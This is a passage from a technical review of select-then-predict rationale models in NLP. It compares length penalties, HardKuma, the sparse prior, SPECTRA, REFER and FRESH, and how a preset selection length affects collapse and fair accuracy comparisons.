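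The 84% for random spans on Movies shows how much the preset share matters. A random 30% of a film review is often more than 200 words, which is usually enough to tell whether the reviewer liked the film. People also rated these random spans about as easy to read as the human rationales, at 3.80 and 3.82 out of 5 on average. A randomly chosen rationale can therefore be non-empty, much shorter than the text, readable and sufficient for a person to guess the label.

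### Later use

Later work still uses the scores of cut models. *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024), which selects words with a type of memory network, copies Guerreiro and Martins's results with the cut and compares its own models with them. Holvoet's 2025 models also kept a fixed share of the input at test time.

Researchers also apply the two selection rules to methods other than jointly trained selectors. *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (2022) applies both rules in the separately trained design that Jain and colleagues proposed, but keeps HardKuma's own mask. Mihaila (2026), in *Learning to Explain*, uses top-k selection to compare methods that explain an existing classifier. There k is a number of words or word pieces instead of a share of the text, so short and long texts from the same dataset get rationales of the same length. The number is 3 for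 film-review sentences, 15 for sentences with grammatical errors, and 9 for hateful or offensive posts.

Mihaila's own method has no preset length, but it always marks at least the highest-scoring token to avoid empty explanations. Like the test-time cut, this rule is appropriate only if every prediction has some supporting evidence in the text. That is not true for documents such as the harmless Wikipedia comments, where the correct rationale is empty.

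Another option is to test several fractions. *ICE* (2026), a method for evaluating explanations of language models, uses fractions from 10% to 50%. For GPT-2 on German text, the ranking of attention-based and gradient-based explanations reversed over this range. The win rate of attention in the faithfulness test rose from 47.2% at a fraction of 10% to 66.6% at 50%, while that of gradients fell from 54.5% to 42.0%. On French text, the same model's results barely changed with the fraction, so the effect of the fraction on one dataset is a poor guide to its effect on another.

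Recent select-then-predict models often set the fraction during training rather than at test time. Dai and Goebel, Liu and colleagues, and Yuan and colleagues all include a preset fraction in the training loss, so the predictor can learn from selections of about that length.

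## Building the length limit into training

A length limit during training prepares the predictor for short selections, and it makes the selector choose among the words from the start.

Paranjape and colleagues measured what a length limit in training adds to a test-time cut on five ERASER tasks. They trained one model with no length term and cut its selections to a preset share only at test time. A second model had the same cut and also a training term, the sparse prior, that pulled its selections towards that share. The second model's weighted F1 was 1.9 to 5.8 points higher, and its token F1 against human rationales was 0.8 to 7.0 points higher. A third model, trained with a fixed penalty for every kept sentence, did better than the first on two tasks, worse on two and the same on one. Unlike all the methods that follow, this penalty does not include a target length.

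### Penalties around a desired length

The **hinge penalty**, λ × max(0, share kept − d), is the gentler length penalty that Jain and colleagues used when they retrained Lei and colleagues' model. Paranjape and colleagues used it as a baseline. In a 100-word text with d = 0.2 and λ = 1, keeping 15 or 20 words adds nothing to the training loss, keeping 30 adds 0.10, and keeping all 100 adds 0.80. The program computes the penalty separately for each document, so a short selection in one does not offset a long selection in another.

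The length limit is soft, so the classifier can still select the entire text if the penalty weight λ is too small. The limit sets no minimum length, so only the prediction loss discourages an empty selection.

In practice, selections can end up well below d, probably in part because masks are sampled randomly. Suppose a text has 15 sentences, d is 0.25, and the selector keeps each sentence with probability 0.25. The average length equals the limit, but 54% of the sampled masks contain four or more sentences and so exceed it. The average penalty is therefore about 0.045λ instead of zero, and the easiest way to reduce it is to lower all the probabilities. Applying the penalty to the average keep probability, which is 0.25 here, instead of to the sampled mask would avoid this effect.

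The desired share, d, also has to stay fixed. When Paranjape and colleagues let training adjust d along with the networks, the selection rate rose to 99% on Movies and 98% on FEVER. With d close to 1, the selector can keep everything without penalty.

Dai and Goebel penalise deviations in both directions, which turns the ceiling into a target:

cost = prediction loss + λ × (number of kept tokens − target share × number of tokens)²

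Their film reviews have 256 tokens each, and the target is to select 10%, or 25.6 tokens. With λ = 0.0001, one of the values they tried, selecting the full text adds 230.4² × 0.0001, or about 5.3, to the loss, while selecting nothing adds only 25.6² × 0.0001, or about 0.07. The penalty therefore strongly discourages a full-text collapse but only weakly discourages an empty one, which the prediction loss still has to prevent.

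Because the formula squares a number of tokens, the same percentage error gets a penalty 100 times as large in a text that is ten times as long. Dai and Goebel avoid this by cutting or padding every review to the same length. For texts of different lengths, squaring the difference between the shares would be safer.

The weight λ still needs tuning. With BERT Small, a smaller version of BERT, the average selection rate was 13.2% at λ = 0.00001 and 10.7% at λ = 0.0001. For some models, the averages at the weakest settings cover only seven to nine of the ten runs, possibly because the others failed. With a suitable weight, the method gets close to its target. Dai and Goebel also tested it on images, where the selector picks square patches instead of words. They varied the target from 5% to 75%, and the average selection rate stayed within 0.6 percentage points of it.

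### Learning the selection from a larger model

Dai and Goebel's paper is mainly about how to train small select-then-predict models, which have more trouble than large ones finding good selections. They use knowledge distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to imitate a larger, already trained "teacher". The teacher is also a select-then-predict model, built from the standard-size BERT and trained with the squared penalty.

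The student's loss has two parts:

loss = 0.3 × student's own cost + 0.7 × imitation loss

The student's own loss is the prediction loss plus the squared penalty, so the student has the same kind of length target as the teacher. The imitation loss uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to compare the two selectors' keep probabilities for every token and the two predictors' label probabilities. This divergence is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. At the start of training, a high temperature makes the teacher's keep probabilities less extreme, so the student first learns roughly which tokens matter. As the temperature falls, the student learns to copy definite choices.

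The table shows percent accuracy on the IMDB film reviews, averaged over ten runs. The select-then-predict models kept 9.7% to 10.3% of the tokens on average.

| Network | Ordinary classifier, full text | Select-then-predict, no teacher | Select-then-predict, with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base (the teacher) | 91.4 | 91.2 | – |
| BERT Small | 88.9 | 88.1 | 90.6 |
| BERT Mini | 87.7 | 86.3 | 89.2 |

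The teacher raised accuracy by 2.5 points for BERT Small and 2.9 points for BERT Mini. Both students did better with a tenth of each review than classifiers of the same size did with all of it, though the comparison favours the students because the full-text classifiers had no teacher. The selection rate had a standard deviation of at most 0.8 percentage points across runs, so none of these runs can have collapsed. If one run out of ten had kept nothing, the standard deviation would have been about 3 points.

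In tests on images, students that learned only by imitating the teacher had a higher loss than those that also learned from the labels.

Dai and Goebel measure success by accuracy at a given selection rate and deliberately leave out agreement with human rationales. They argue that a model trained on biased data might base a cancer diagnosis on the hospital's name, and that a rationale showing only that name would be useful because it would reveal the problem. This is a fair point about faithfulness, but high accuracy at a fixed length cannot rule out label-coded selection. If the teacher had learned such a code, a student that copies its selections could learn it too.

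### HardKuma and an average target

Bastings and colleagues set a target for the average selection rate and let training find the penalty weight that achieves it. This requires a mask with useful gradients and a way to compute the expected selection rate. Their HardKuma distribution provides both. A program produces the mask entry for one word as follows:

1. The selector outputs two positive numbers, a and b. They determine the shape of a Kumaraswamy distribution, which covers the numbers between 0 and 1.
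2. The program draws a number u evenly between 0 and 1 and computes k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a). The result is a random draw from the Kumaraswamy distribution.
3. It stretches the range past both ends by computing t = l + (r − l)k, for example with l = −0.1 and r = 1.1.
4. It clips the result, so that any t below 0 becomes exactly 0 and any t above 1 becomes exactly 1.

With a = b = 0.5, three draws might look like this:

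| u | k | t (stretched) | Mask entry (clipped) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.036 | −0.057 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.563 | 0.575 | 0.575 |
| 0.9 | 0.980 | 1.076 | 1 |

Without the stretching, a draw would almost never be exactly 0 or 1. All the randomness comes from u, so the sampling is a form of reparameterisation and ordinary gradients can reach the selector.

The probability that a draw falls below k is F(k) = 1 − (1 − kᵃ)ᵇ. A word's entry is 0 when its draw is below −l/(r − l), which is 0.083 in the example, so the probability of dropping the word is F(0.083) = 0.157. The entry is exactly 1 with probability 0.206, and otherwise it lies between 0 and 1. A word with an in-between entry counts as kept, because some of its information reaches the predictor. If the selector treats words independently, the expected selection rate is the average, over all words, of the probability that the entry isn't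 0. The program can compute this exactly, so sampling noise doesn't affect the length term. A similar formula gives the expected number of switches.

Training then uses Lagrangian relaxation:

cost = prediction loss + λ × (expected selection rate − target rate)

Training adjusts the networks to lower this loss and adjusts λ to raise it. A simple update adds η × (expected rate − target rate) to λ after each training step, where η is a small step size. If the target is 0.13, the current rate is 0.60 and η is 0.1, λ rises by 0.047. It keeps rising until the rate drops below 0.13, then starts to fall. The formula allows λ to become negative, which rewards longer selections, so the rate is pushed toward the target from both above and below. If an implementation keeps λ above zero, the target is only an upper limit.

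On beer reviews, HardKuma selected exactly the specified shares of the text, 13% for appearance and 7% each for smell and palate. Bastings and colleagues also used it to select word pairs when comparing two sentences, and it kept 8.5% of the pairs when the target was 10%.

The target applies only to the average across reviews, so a selector could still keep some reviews whole and nothing of the others. It also applies to the expected rate in training, whereas at test time the model uses the most likely outcome for each word (0, 1 or a value in between). If every word had a 60% chance of being dropped and a 40% chance of being kept, the expected selection rate would be 40%, but the model would select nothing at test time. This mismatch may have contributed to the empty selections that Guerreiro and Martins got with some seeds.

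### The sparse prior

Paranjape and colleagues select whole sentences and give the selector a target for each sentence's keep probability. They call this target π, the "prior". If θ is the keep probability that the selector assigns to a sentence, the cost is:

cost = prediction loss + β × sum over sentences of [θ ln(θ/π) + (1 − θ) ln((1 − θ)/(1 − π))]

The expression in brackets is the KL divergence between two weighted coins, one with probability θ and the other with probability π. For π = 0.25, it has these values:

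| Keep probability θ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence | 0.29 | 0 | 0.14 | 1.39 |

With β = 1, which Paranjape and colleagues used, keeping every sentence of a 15-sentence text with probability 1 would add 20.8 to the loss, and dropping every sentence would add 4.3. Guessing between two equally common classes gives a prediction loss of only 0.69, so neither extreme could improve predictions enough to offset its penalty.

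The term also discourages firm decisions, not only wrong lengths. In the same calculation, definitely keeping four of the 15 sentences and definitely dropping the other 11 would add 8.7, twice as much as keeping nothing, while giving every sentence a probability of 0.25 adds nothing. The probabilities are therefore most useful as a ranking, which is how Paranjape and colleagues use them at test time, when the model keeps the share π of sentences with the highest probabilities. They chose this rule because sampling would give a different selection each time, and because the probabilities could be in the right order even if they were all too high or too low.

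The term comes from the information bottleneck, a principle for compressing data. The selection should contain as little information as possible about the input while still predicting the label. In the derivation, this becomes a requirement that the mask depend as little as possible on the input text. Paranjape and colleagues point out that a mask of all ones fully meets this requirement, because it is the same for every text, yet it passes on the entire text. The fixed value of π excludes this mask. With π = 0.25, the penalty for the all-ones mask is 1.39 per sentence. If π could rise to 1 during training, the penalty would fall to zero.

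They also tried learning π. The derivation then requires another term, π multiplied by the entropy of the input, which can be ignored only when π is constant. The entropy is unknown, so they replaced it with a weight they had to choose. With this term, the learned models selected 45% of the sentences on Movies and 14% on FEVER, fairly close to the hand-picked values of 40% and 20%. Another version selected 98% and 96%, apparently because it lacked the term. Someone therefore still has to set a number that controls the length, either π itself or the weight.

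For the main experiments, the researchers tried values of π from 5% to 50% and chose the ones whose selections best matched human rationales on validation data. They used the test set for BeerAdvocate because only its test set has human rationales. The choice of selection length therefore depended on human annotations, even though the models were trained only on labels.

To see whether training reached the targets, they measured the average share of sentences in the selectors' masks over 100 runs:

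| Dataset | Target | Hinge penalty | Sparse prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| MultiRC | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Movies | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| BoolQ | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Evidence Inference | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

With the sparse prior, the selected length was never more than 0.02 from the target. With the hinge penalty, it was always below the target, and on BoolQ it was only a fifth of the intended length. Random sampling can explain the small shortfalls on FEVER and Movies, but hardly the large one on BoolQ. That one probably arose mainly because the penalty does nothing to lengthen selections that are already too short.

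Paranjape and colleagues suggest that the sparse prior also adapts the length to each document, because the number of selected sentences varied more than with the hinge penalty (a variance of 1.67 compared with 1.14 on MultiRC). This is weak evidence of adaptation, because chance alone makes longer selections vary more. If a selector kept each of 15 sentences at random with probability 0.26, the variance would be 2.9, compared with 1.5 at a probability of 0.11.

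The sparse prior also works with other mask distributions. Combining it with the Kumaraswamy distribution raised validation F1 by 0.9 points on FEVER and 1.9 points on Movies, but hardly changed agreement with human rationales.

### SPECTRA's budget

Guerreiro and Martins build the limit into the selector itself, so no penalty weight can be too small to enforce it. Their model, SPECTRA, gives each word a score sᵢ and then looks for the mask z that maximises

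sum of sᵢzᵢ + r × (number of neighbouring pairs in which both words are kept)

subject to the constraint that the mask keeps at most B words. The budget B is a preset percentage of the document's length. The bonus r favours phrases over scattered words.

Trying every mask would take far too long, so SPECTRA uses dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by storing the answers to smaller ones. The program goes through the text one word at a time. For each number of words used so far, b, it stores the best total for masks that keep the current word and for masks that drop it:

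keep(i, b) = sᵢ + the larger of drop(i − 1, b − 1) and keep(i − 1, b − 1) + r

drop(i, b) = the larger of drop(i − 1, b) and keep(i − 1, b)

The following table shows this for the last four words of the sample beer review, using the scores from the test-time example, a budget of two words and r = 0.1.

| Word | Score | One word used, keeps this word | One word used, drops this word | Two words used, keeps this word | Two words used, drops this word |
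|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| taste | 0.90 | 0.90 | – | – | – |
| is | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 1.62 | – |
| truly | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.71 | 1.62 |
| wonderful | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | **1.86** | 1.71 |

The best total is 1.86, the sum of 0.95 for "wonderful", 0.81 for "truly" and a bonus of 0.1 for keeping neighbouring words. Without the bonus, the best choice would be "taste" and "wonderful", with a total of 1.85. The bonus provides a compromise between top-k and contiguous selection. Guerreiro and Martins used much smaller bonuses of 0.001 and 0.005.

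The number of stored totals grows with the length of the text multiplied by the budget. Since the budget is a percentage of the length, a text twice as long takes about four times as much computation. On the short sentences of SST, one pass through the training data took 20 seconds, compared with 18 for HardKuma. On the long reviews of IMDB, it took 600 seconds, compared with 120 for HardKuma.

Every entry in the exact solution is 0 or 1, which again leaves the selector without a useful gradient. SPECTRA therefore uses LP-SparseMAP (Niculae and Martins, 2020), which allows entries between 0 and 1 and subtracts half the sum of their squares from the total. This makes the best mask change gradually with the scores.

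Without the neighbour bonus, each entry is sᵢ − c, clipped to lie between 0 and 1. The constant c is zero if the entries already fit the budget, and otherwise just large enough to make them add up to B. For the four words in the table, c is 0.32 and the entries are 0.58, 0.30, 0.49 and 0.63. They add up to 2, but all four words partly reach the predictor, because in training the budget limits the sum of the entries, not the number of words with an entry above zero.

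Dividing the scores by a small temperature pushes the entries toward 0 or 1. At a temperature of 0.1, the entries become 0.95, 0, 0.05 and 1. Guerreiro and Martins used temperatures between 0.05 and 0.2 in training and 0.001 at test time. At 0.001, nearly every entry is 0 or 1, so the budget limits the number of words as intended.

SPECTRA draws no random masks and has exact gradients, so it avoids the noise that makes REINFORCE unreliable. It also cannot collapse to selecting the full text, because the selection cannot exceed the document's budget. But the budget is only an upper limit, so if the selector gave every word a negative score, the best mask would be empty. This does not seem to have happened on BeerAdvocate, where all five seeds had token F1 scores between 0.56 and 0.68, compared with 0 for an empty selection.

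A budget can also be too small. In runs with a single seed, F1 on SST was 0.58 with a budget of 2% and 0.80 with budgets of 10% and 20%. On IMDB, it was about 0.89 or 0.90 with every budget from 2% to 20%.

### Training through top-k selection

A program can also apply top-k selection at every training step, so that the selector keeps the same share of each document from the beginning. This selection has no useful gradient either. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini (2023), in *REFER*, estimate a gradient by comparing two top-k selections:

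1. Add random noise to the scores and select the top k words. Call this mask r₁.
2. Run the predictor with this mask and compute how the loss would change if each mask entry increased.
3. Lower the scores of words whose inclusion raises the loss, and raise the scores of words whose inclusion lowers it. Add the same noise as before and select the top k again. Call this mask r₂.
4. Use r₁ − r₂ as the gradient for the scores.

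Suppose k is 2, the noise is zero, and the first mask keeps "taste" and "wonderful", which score 0.90 and 0.95, but not "truly", which scores 0.81. If the loss indicates that "truly" would be more useful than "taste", step 3 might raise the score for "truly" to 1.01 and lower the score for "taste" to 0.80. The second mask then keeps "truly" and "wonderful". Subtracting the second mask from the first gives +1 for "taste", −1 for "truly" and 0 for "wonderful". Training moves scores against this gradient, so it lowers the score for "taste" and raises the one for "truly".

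The size of the change in step 3 matters, because a change that is too small leaves the selection the same. REFER uses AIMLE, a version of this estimator that adjusts the size automatically. (The formula printed in the paper adds the loss gradient to the scores in step 3. For a loss that training minimises, one has to subtract it, as here.)

This procedure prevents the model from selecting all or none of the words in any document, provided that k is at least 1 and less than the document's length. But REFER isn't strictly a select-then-predict model, because its main prediction loss uses the full text. The selection is used in two further losses, which correspond to the sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores. Both scores favour selecting everything, so the fixed k is essential here too. To guarantee that dropped words cannot influence the label, one would have to compute both the main loss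 and the predictions from the selected words alone.

A fixed length doesn't ensure a good choice of words. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini tested the method on e-SNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Adding human-marked words to training raised the token F1 score from 0.44 to 0.81, while the macro F1 score for the labels was almost the same, at 90.7% and 91.1%.

They also trained a model to select 50% of the words and tested it at other percentages. They describe its agreement with human rationales as roughly stable, which suggests that the selector had learned a useful ranking and might not need retraining for every length.

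### FRESH and separate training

Jain and colleagues avoid joint training altogether. Their method, FRESH, uses top-k or contiguous selection to prepare a new dataset of fragments and then trains an ordinary classifier on it:

1. Train a BERT classifier on the full texts and their labels.
2. Use this classifier to give each word in each text an importance score.
3. Keep a preset share of each text by one of the two selection rules.
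4. Train a new BERT classifier on these fragments and the original labels.
5. For a new text, repeat steps 2 and 3 and give the fragment to the new classifier. The fragment is the rationale.

For step 2, Jain and colleagues tried gradients and attention. BERT adds a special token to each text to represent the whole text. For attention, they took the second-to-last layer's attention weights from this token to each word, averaged them over BERT's parallel attention "heads", and added up the weights of the pieces where BERT had split a word.

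The scores do not have to explain the first classifier faithfully, because the new classifier makes the final prediction from the fragment alone. But the choice of words can still carry information about the label, as in other select-then-predict models.

Since every fragment has the preset length, the selection cannot collapse to all of the input or none of it. The new classifier also trains on the same kind of fragment it will receive later. No penalty weight has to be tuned, and interlocking is impossible because the predictor does not affect the selection. However, this also means the selection cannot improve when the predictor does badly with it. Jain and colleagues also acknowledge that FRESH cannot shorten or extend a rationale after selecting it.

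One variation chose the highest-scoring words across the whole dataset instead of within each text, which fixes the average length but lets individual lengths differ. It performed about as well as the version with a fixed share per text. A second variation trained a separate network to predict which words step 3 would keep. This did not improve the results, but it lets researchers add human-marked words as training data, which helped slightly on Evidence Inference but not on MultiRC. A network that decides on each word separately can select more or less than the preset share, so it would need its own length limit.

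### The limits compared

The table describes each method in its standard form. For the sparse prior, it covers only the training term, because the cut that Paranjape and colleagues add at test time prevents the classifier from selecting all of its input or none of it.

| Method | Where the limit applies | Ceiling or target | Full-text collapse | Empty collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge penalty | Each document | Soft ceiling | Discouraged, if λ is large enough | Possible |
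| Squared penalty | Each document | Soft target | Strongly discouraged, if λ is large enough | Weakly discouraged |
| HardKuma with Lagrangian relaxation | Average over documents | Target | Excluded if training meets the target | Excluded in training if it meets the target, but possible at test time |
| Sparse prior | Average over documents | Soft target | Strongly discouraged | Discouraged, but less |
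| SPECTRA | Each document | Hard ceiling | Excluded | Possible if all scores are negative |
| Training through top-k selection | Each document | Exact length | Excluded | Excluded |
| FRESH | Each document | Exact length | Excluded | Excluded |

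## What a preset fraction does to comparisons between models

Besides preventing collapse, a preset fraction makes models easier to compare. Accuracy tends to rise with the amount of text the predictor receives, so a model that keeps most of each document has an advantage over one that keeps a tenth. Jain and colleagues give this as their reason for testing all models at one length per dataset. Paranjape and colleagues gave every model the same budget of sentences to make the comparison fair.

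Their models with a learned length illustrate the problem. Some of these models kept nearly the whole text. The table gives weighted F1 on validation data, in percent.

| Version | Movies: share kept | Movies: F1 | FEVER: share kept | FEVER: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge penalty | 99% | 89.9 | 98% | **89.0** |
| Sparse prior, without the extra term | 98% | **91.0** | 96% | 88.5 |
| Sparse prior, with the extra term | 45% | 87.0 | 14% | 85.6 |

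On both datasets, the most accurate of the three versions kept 98% of the text and so explained almost nothing. Anyone choosing by accuracy would pick a collapsed selector both times.

Some comparisons between models are valid even when the models keep different amounts of text. If the more accurate model also keeps less text, its advantage can't come from keeping more. On SST, for example, Guerreiro and Martins report an F1 score of 0.82 for sparsemax, which kept 17% of the words on average, and 0.81 for fusedmax, which kept 60%. But HardKuma scored 0.80 with 15% of the words. These numbers don't show whether fusedmax beat it by choosing better words or by keeping four times as many, so a comparison like this one needs a common length.

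### Scores at a common length

Jain and colleagues compared FRESH with HardKuma and Lei and colleagues' model. FRESH trains its classifier on fragments of the preset length. They cut the other two models' selections to that length at test time. The table gives macro F1 for top-k selection, averaged over five seeds, with the lowest and highest scores in brackets. FRESH appears twice because its word scores can come from attention or from gradients.

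| Dataset | Share kept | Full text | FRESH, attention | FRESH, gradients | Lei and colleagues' model | HardKuma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 20% | 0.90 | 0.81 (0.80–0.82) | 0.68 (0.67–0.70) | 0.74 (0.47–0.84) | 0.59 (0.58–0.61) |
| AGNews | 20% | 0.94 | 0.91 (0.90–0.91) | 0.86 (0.85–0.86) | 0.92 (0.90–0.92) | 0.72 (0.19–0.80) |
| Evidence Inference | 10% | 0.73 | 0.66 (0.64–0.70) | 0.62 (0.61–0.64) | 0.47 (0.38–0.53) | 0.50 (0.38–0.60) |
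| Movies | 30% | 0.95 | 0.94 (0.93–0.95) | 0.93 (0.92–0.94) | 0.87 (0.80–0.91) | – |
| MultiRC | 20% | 0.68 | 0.63 (0.62–0.64) | 0.66 (0.65–0.67) | 0.64 (0.61–0.65) | 0.44 (0.30–0.55) |

FRESH scores close to a classifier that reads the full text on Movies and MultiRC, and its scores vary much less between seeds than those of the jointly trained models. It has a large lead over Lei and colleagues' model on Evidence Inference and Movies but no lead on AGNews. On SST and MultiRC, the comparison depends on how FRESH scores words. It does worse than Lei and colleagues' model on SST when it uses gradients, and slightly worse on MultiRC when it uses attention.

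The averages also don't show how the jointly trained models fail. On SST, Lei and colleagues' model averaged 0.74 over five seeds, but its worst seed scored 0.47, about as well as random guessing. The other four must have averaged about 0.81, which is FRESH's score. Describing the model as seven points worse than FRESH is therefore misleading, because it did about as well as FRESH in four runs and failed in one. That difference would matter to someone who can train a model several times and keep the best run on validation data.

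HardKuma's scores on SST tell another story, because all five seeds scored between 0.58 and 0.61. That looks less like bad luck in one run than like something wrong in every run. On MultiRC, its worst seed scored 0.30, which is what a model would get by always giving the less common of the two answers. On AGNews, the worst seed scored 0.19, below the 0.25 that one would expect from random guessing among four classes. (The average of 0.72 there can't be right for five runs in that range, because four runs at 0.80 and one at 0.19 would average only 0.68.)

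### HardKuma with and without the cut

Guerreiro and Martins cut the selections from their variants of Lei and colleagues' model in the same way but kept HardKuma's own selection rule. The table gives each model's average F1 score over five seeds, with top-k selection for those variants.

| Model | Rule at test time | SST | AGNews | IMDB | Hotels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | – | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
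| Lei and colleagues' model, REINFORCE | Cut | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| The same, with a moving average | Cut | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| The same, with Gumbel-softmax | Cut | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| HardKuma | Its own | 0.80 | – | – | 0.90 |
| Sparsemax | Its own | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Fusedmax | Its own | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| SPECTRA | Budget | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

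The table omits two HardKuma scores because the averages Guerreiro and Martins report for AGNews and IMDB fall outside the ranges given beside them. The two averages may have been swapped. Without these scores, SST is the only dataset on which HardKuma can be compared across the two papers.

| SST | Jain and colleagues | Guerreiro and Martins |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Lei and colleagues' model, cut to 20% | 0.74 | 0.76 |
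| HardKuma | 0.59 (cut to 20%) | 0.80 (own rule, 15% kept) |

The cut may not account for the whole gap of 21 points, because Jain and colleagues also used BERT instead of a small recurrent network and did not tune HardKuma. Guerreiro and Martins did tune it, and they say that tuning had a big impact.

Lei and colleagues' model helps to separate these explanations, because both papers limited its selections to 20% of the input. It scored 0.74 in one and 0.76 in the other, so the change of network made little difference to its average. HardKuma's much larger gap probably comes from something that changed only for HardKuma, as its test-time rule and tuning both did. The network could still matter more for HardKuma, since Jain and colleagues suspect that methods like it train badly when most of BERT's layers are fixed, as they were here.

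The length itself can hardly be the cause. SPECTRA's F1 on SST was 0.80 with budgets of both 15% and 20%, which differ by less than one word for an SST sentence of average length (17 words).

The way Jain and colleagues chose the final version of each model may have made the cut more harmful. They kept the version with the best validation F1, which tends to favour HardKuma versions that select almost everything. If they computed F1 before the cut, they may have picked the versions whose predictors had been trained least on short selections, and then limited those predictors to three words per sentence.

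If the HardKuma model kept every word, dropping the cut would not have made the comparison fair either. The model would have scored close to 0.90 on SST, higher than FRESH, without explaining anything. The cut is useful because it lowers such a model's score, which makes its failure to explain visible. But a reader may take the score of 0.59 to mean that HardKuma picks poor words, when it may mean that this HardKuma model never learned to pick words at all.

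To settle the matter, someone would have to train HardKuma once with good settings and publish the scores of the same networks under both rules.

Differences between networks complicate comparisons of rationale quality even more than comparisons of accuracy. On beer aroma, Yuan and colleagues tested four select-then-predict methods with BERT and with a one-layer GRU. Agreement with human rationales was 10 to 15 points higher with the GRU for every method. The best method with the GRU was G-RAT, which adds a module to guide the selection, at 52.9% to FR's 50.2%. With BERT, the best was FR, at 39.5% to G-RAT's 38.4%. A new method on one network is therefore not comparable with an old method on another, even when their rationales are the same length.

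### The same network and the same cut

Paranjape and colleagues' model trained without a length term is a cleaner test, because it has the same BERT network and the same test-time cut as their other models. The scores are weighted F1 on the test sets, in percent.

| Dataset | Share of sentences kept | Full text | No length term | Hinge penalty | Sparse prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 20% | 89.5 | 82.8 | 83.3 | 84.7 |
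| MultiRC | 25% | 66.8 | 60.1 | 61.7 | 62.1 |
| Movies | 40% | 91.0 | 78.2 | 81.8 | 84.0 |
| BoolQ | 20% | 65.6 | 62.5 | 63.7 | 65.2 |
| Evidence Inference | 20% | 52.1 | 43.0 | 44.7 | 46.3 |

On Movies, the model without a length term scored 12.8 points below the full text. Training with the sparse prior recovered 5.8 of those points, or about 45%. On the other tasks, it recovered between 28% (FEVER) and 87% (BoolQ) of the gap. The Movies test set has only 199 reviews, so 5.8 points is about 12 reviews. But the sparse prior also helped on every other task, and on the validation data for all five.

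In a table that reports a single length, such a baseline would look two to six points worse than a model trained for that length, even though both use the same network and test-time rule. The gap matters to anyone who needs short rationales, but it is not evidence that the baseline's basic design is worse, since adding a length term to its training would remove the gap.

Paranjape and colleagues suggest that the length terms help by acting as regularisation, which keeps the model from fitting accidental details of the training data. Another explanation is that the terms train the predictor on short selections. Testing the baseline without the cut could help distinguish these explanations. If the baseline then matched the full-text model's 91.0 on Movies, the cut would account for its lower score. If it still fell short, training without a length term would have made the model worse in general.

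The losses here are much smaller than HardKuma's 21 points on SST. This may be because these models select whole sentences, so even after the cut the predictor receives ordinary prose rather than a few scattered words.

### How demanding is the length?

Comparing models at a common length is a good test only if that length is short enough for the choice of words to matter. If almost any selection of that length is enough to predict the label, every model will score well, including one that chooses words at random.

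In Jain and colleagues' study, human readers labelled 84% of film reviews correctly from a random span of 30% of the text, and 92% from FRESH's spans of the same length. Guessing would give about 50%, so most of the improvement over guessing comes from seeing a random 30% of the review. FRESH's choice of span adds only eight points.

Readers were also nearly as confident with the random spans (3.18 on a scale from 1 to 4) as with FRESH's (3.31). With 100 reviews, an eight-point lead isn't far beyond what chance could produce.

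Separate words made a harder test, on which FRESH raised readers' accuracy from 65% to 87%, a 22-point gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. So the results with separate words show that FRESH finds useful words, while those with single spans of the same length leave some doubt. On MultiRC, readers reached 87% with the human-marked evidence, but FRESH led random selection by only four points with single spans and seven with separate words. FRESH therefore achieved little of the improvement that was possible on that task.

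Guerreiro and Martins tried different budgets with SPECTRA, and the F1 scores, which come from a single seed, show which lengths are hard for trained classifiers.

| Budget | SST | AGNews | IMDB | Hotels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| 5% | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

On film and hotel reviews, models score almost as well with 2% of the text as with 20%. On AGNews, the score stops rising at about 10%. The usual preset share of 20% is therefore lenient on AGNews, which may be why Lei and colleagues' model, FRESH, SPECTRA and sparsemax all score between 0.91 and 0.93 there. A test at 2% or 5% might separate them. On SST, 20% of the text is three words, so a model that picks the wrong three has little other information for classifying the text.

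A random-selection baseline would be useful in any table of accuracies at a fixed length. If a classifier trained on random 30% fragments of film reviews scored 0.90, a score of 0.94 with the selector would be weak evidence that the selector chooses well.

### Accuracy at several lengths

Bastings and colleagues trained models for many lengths and plotted accuracy against the share of text each one kept, so they didn't have to choose one length. They used the version of SST with five classes, from very negative to very positive, so the scores are much lower than those above. HardKuma was more accurate than Lei and colleagues' design at every share tested. At about 40% of the text, it scored 45.8% on the test set, compared with 42.2% for Lei and colleagues' design and 47.4% for a model that read everything.

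A curve like this supports a stronger claim than a single pair of scores, because HardKuma's lead doesn't depend on one length the researchers happened to pick. It also shows how much text a task needs. Bastings and colleagues say that HardKuma reaches full-text performance with around 40% of the text. This holds on the validation data, but on the test set HardKuma was still 1.6 points short. Each point on the curve is a model trained for its own length, so nothing is cut at test time.

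In their curves for beer ratings, HardKuma had a clearly lower error than Lei and colleagues' design when both kept little text, but the gap narrowed as they kept more. A comparison at a single preset length could therefore have shown either a clear lead for HardKuma or a near tie, depending on the length. On FEVER, Paranjape and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the preset share while agreement with the short human rationales fell. The sparse prior was more accurate than the hinge penalty at every share they tested.

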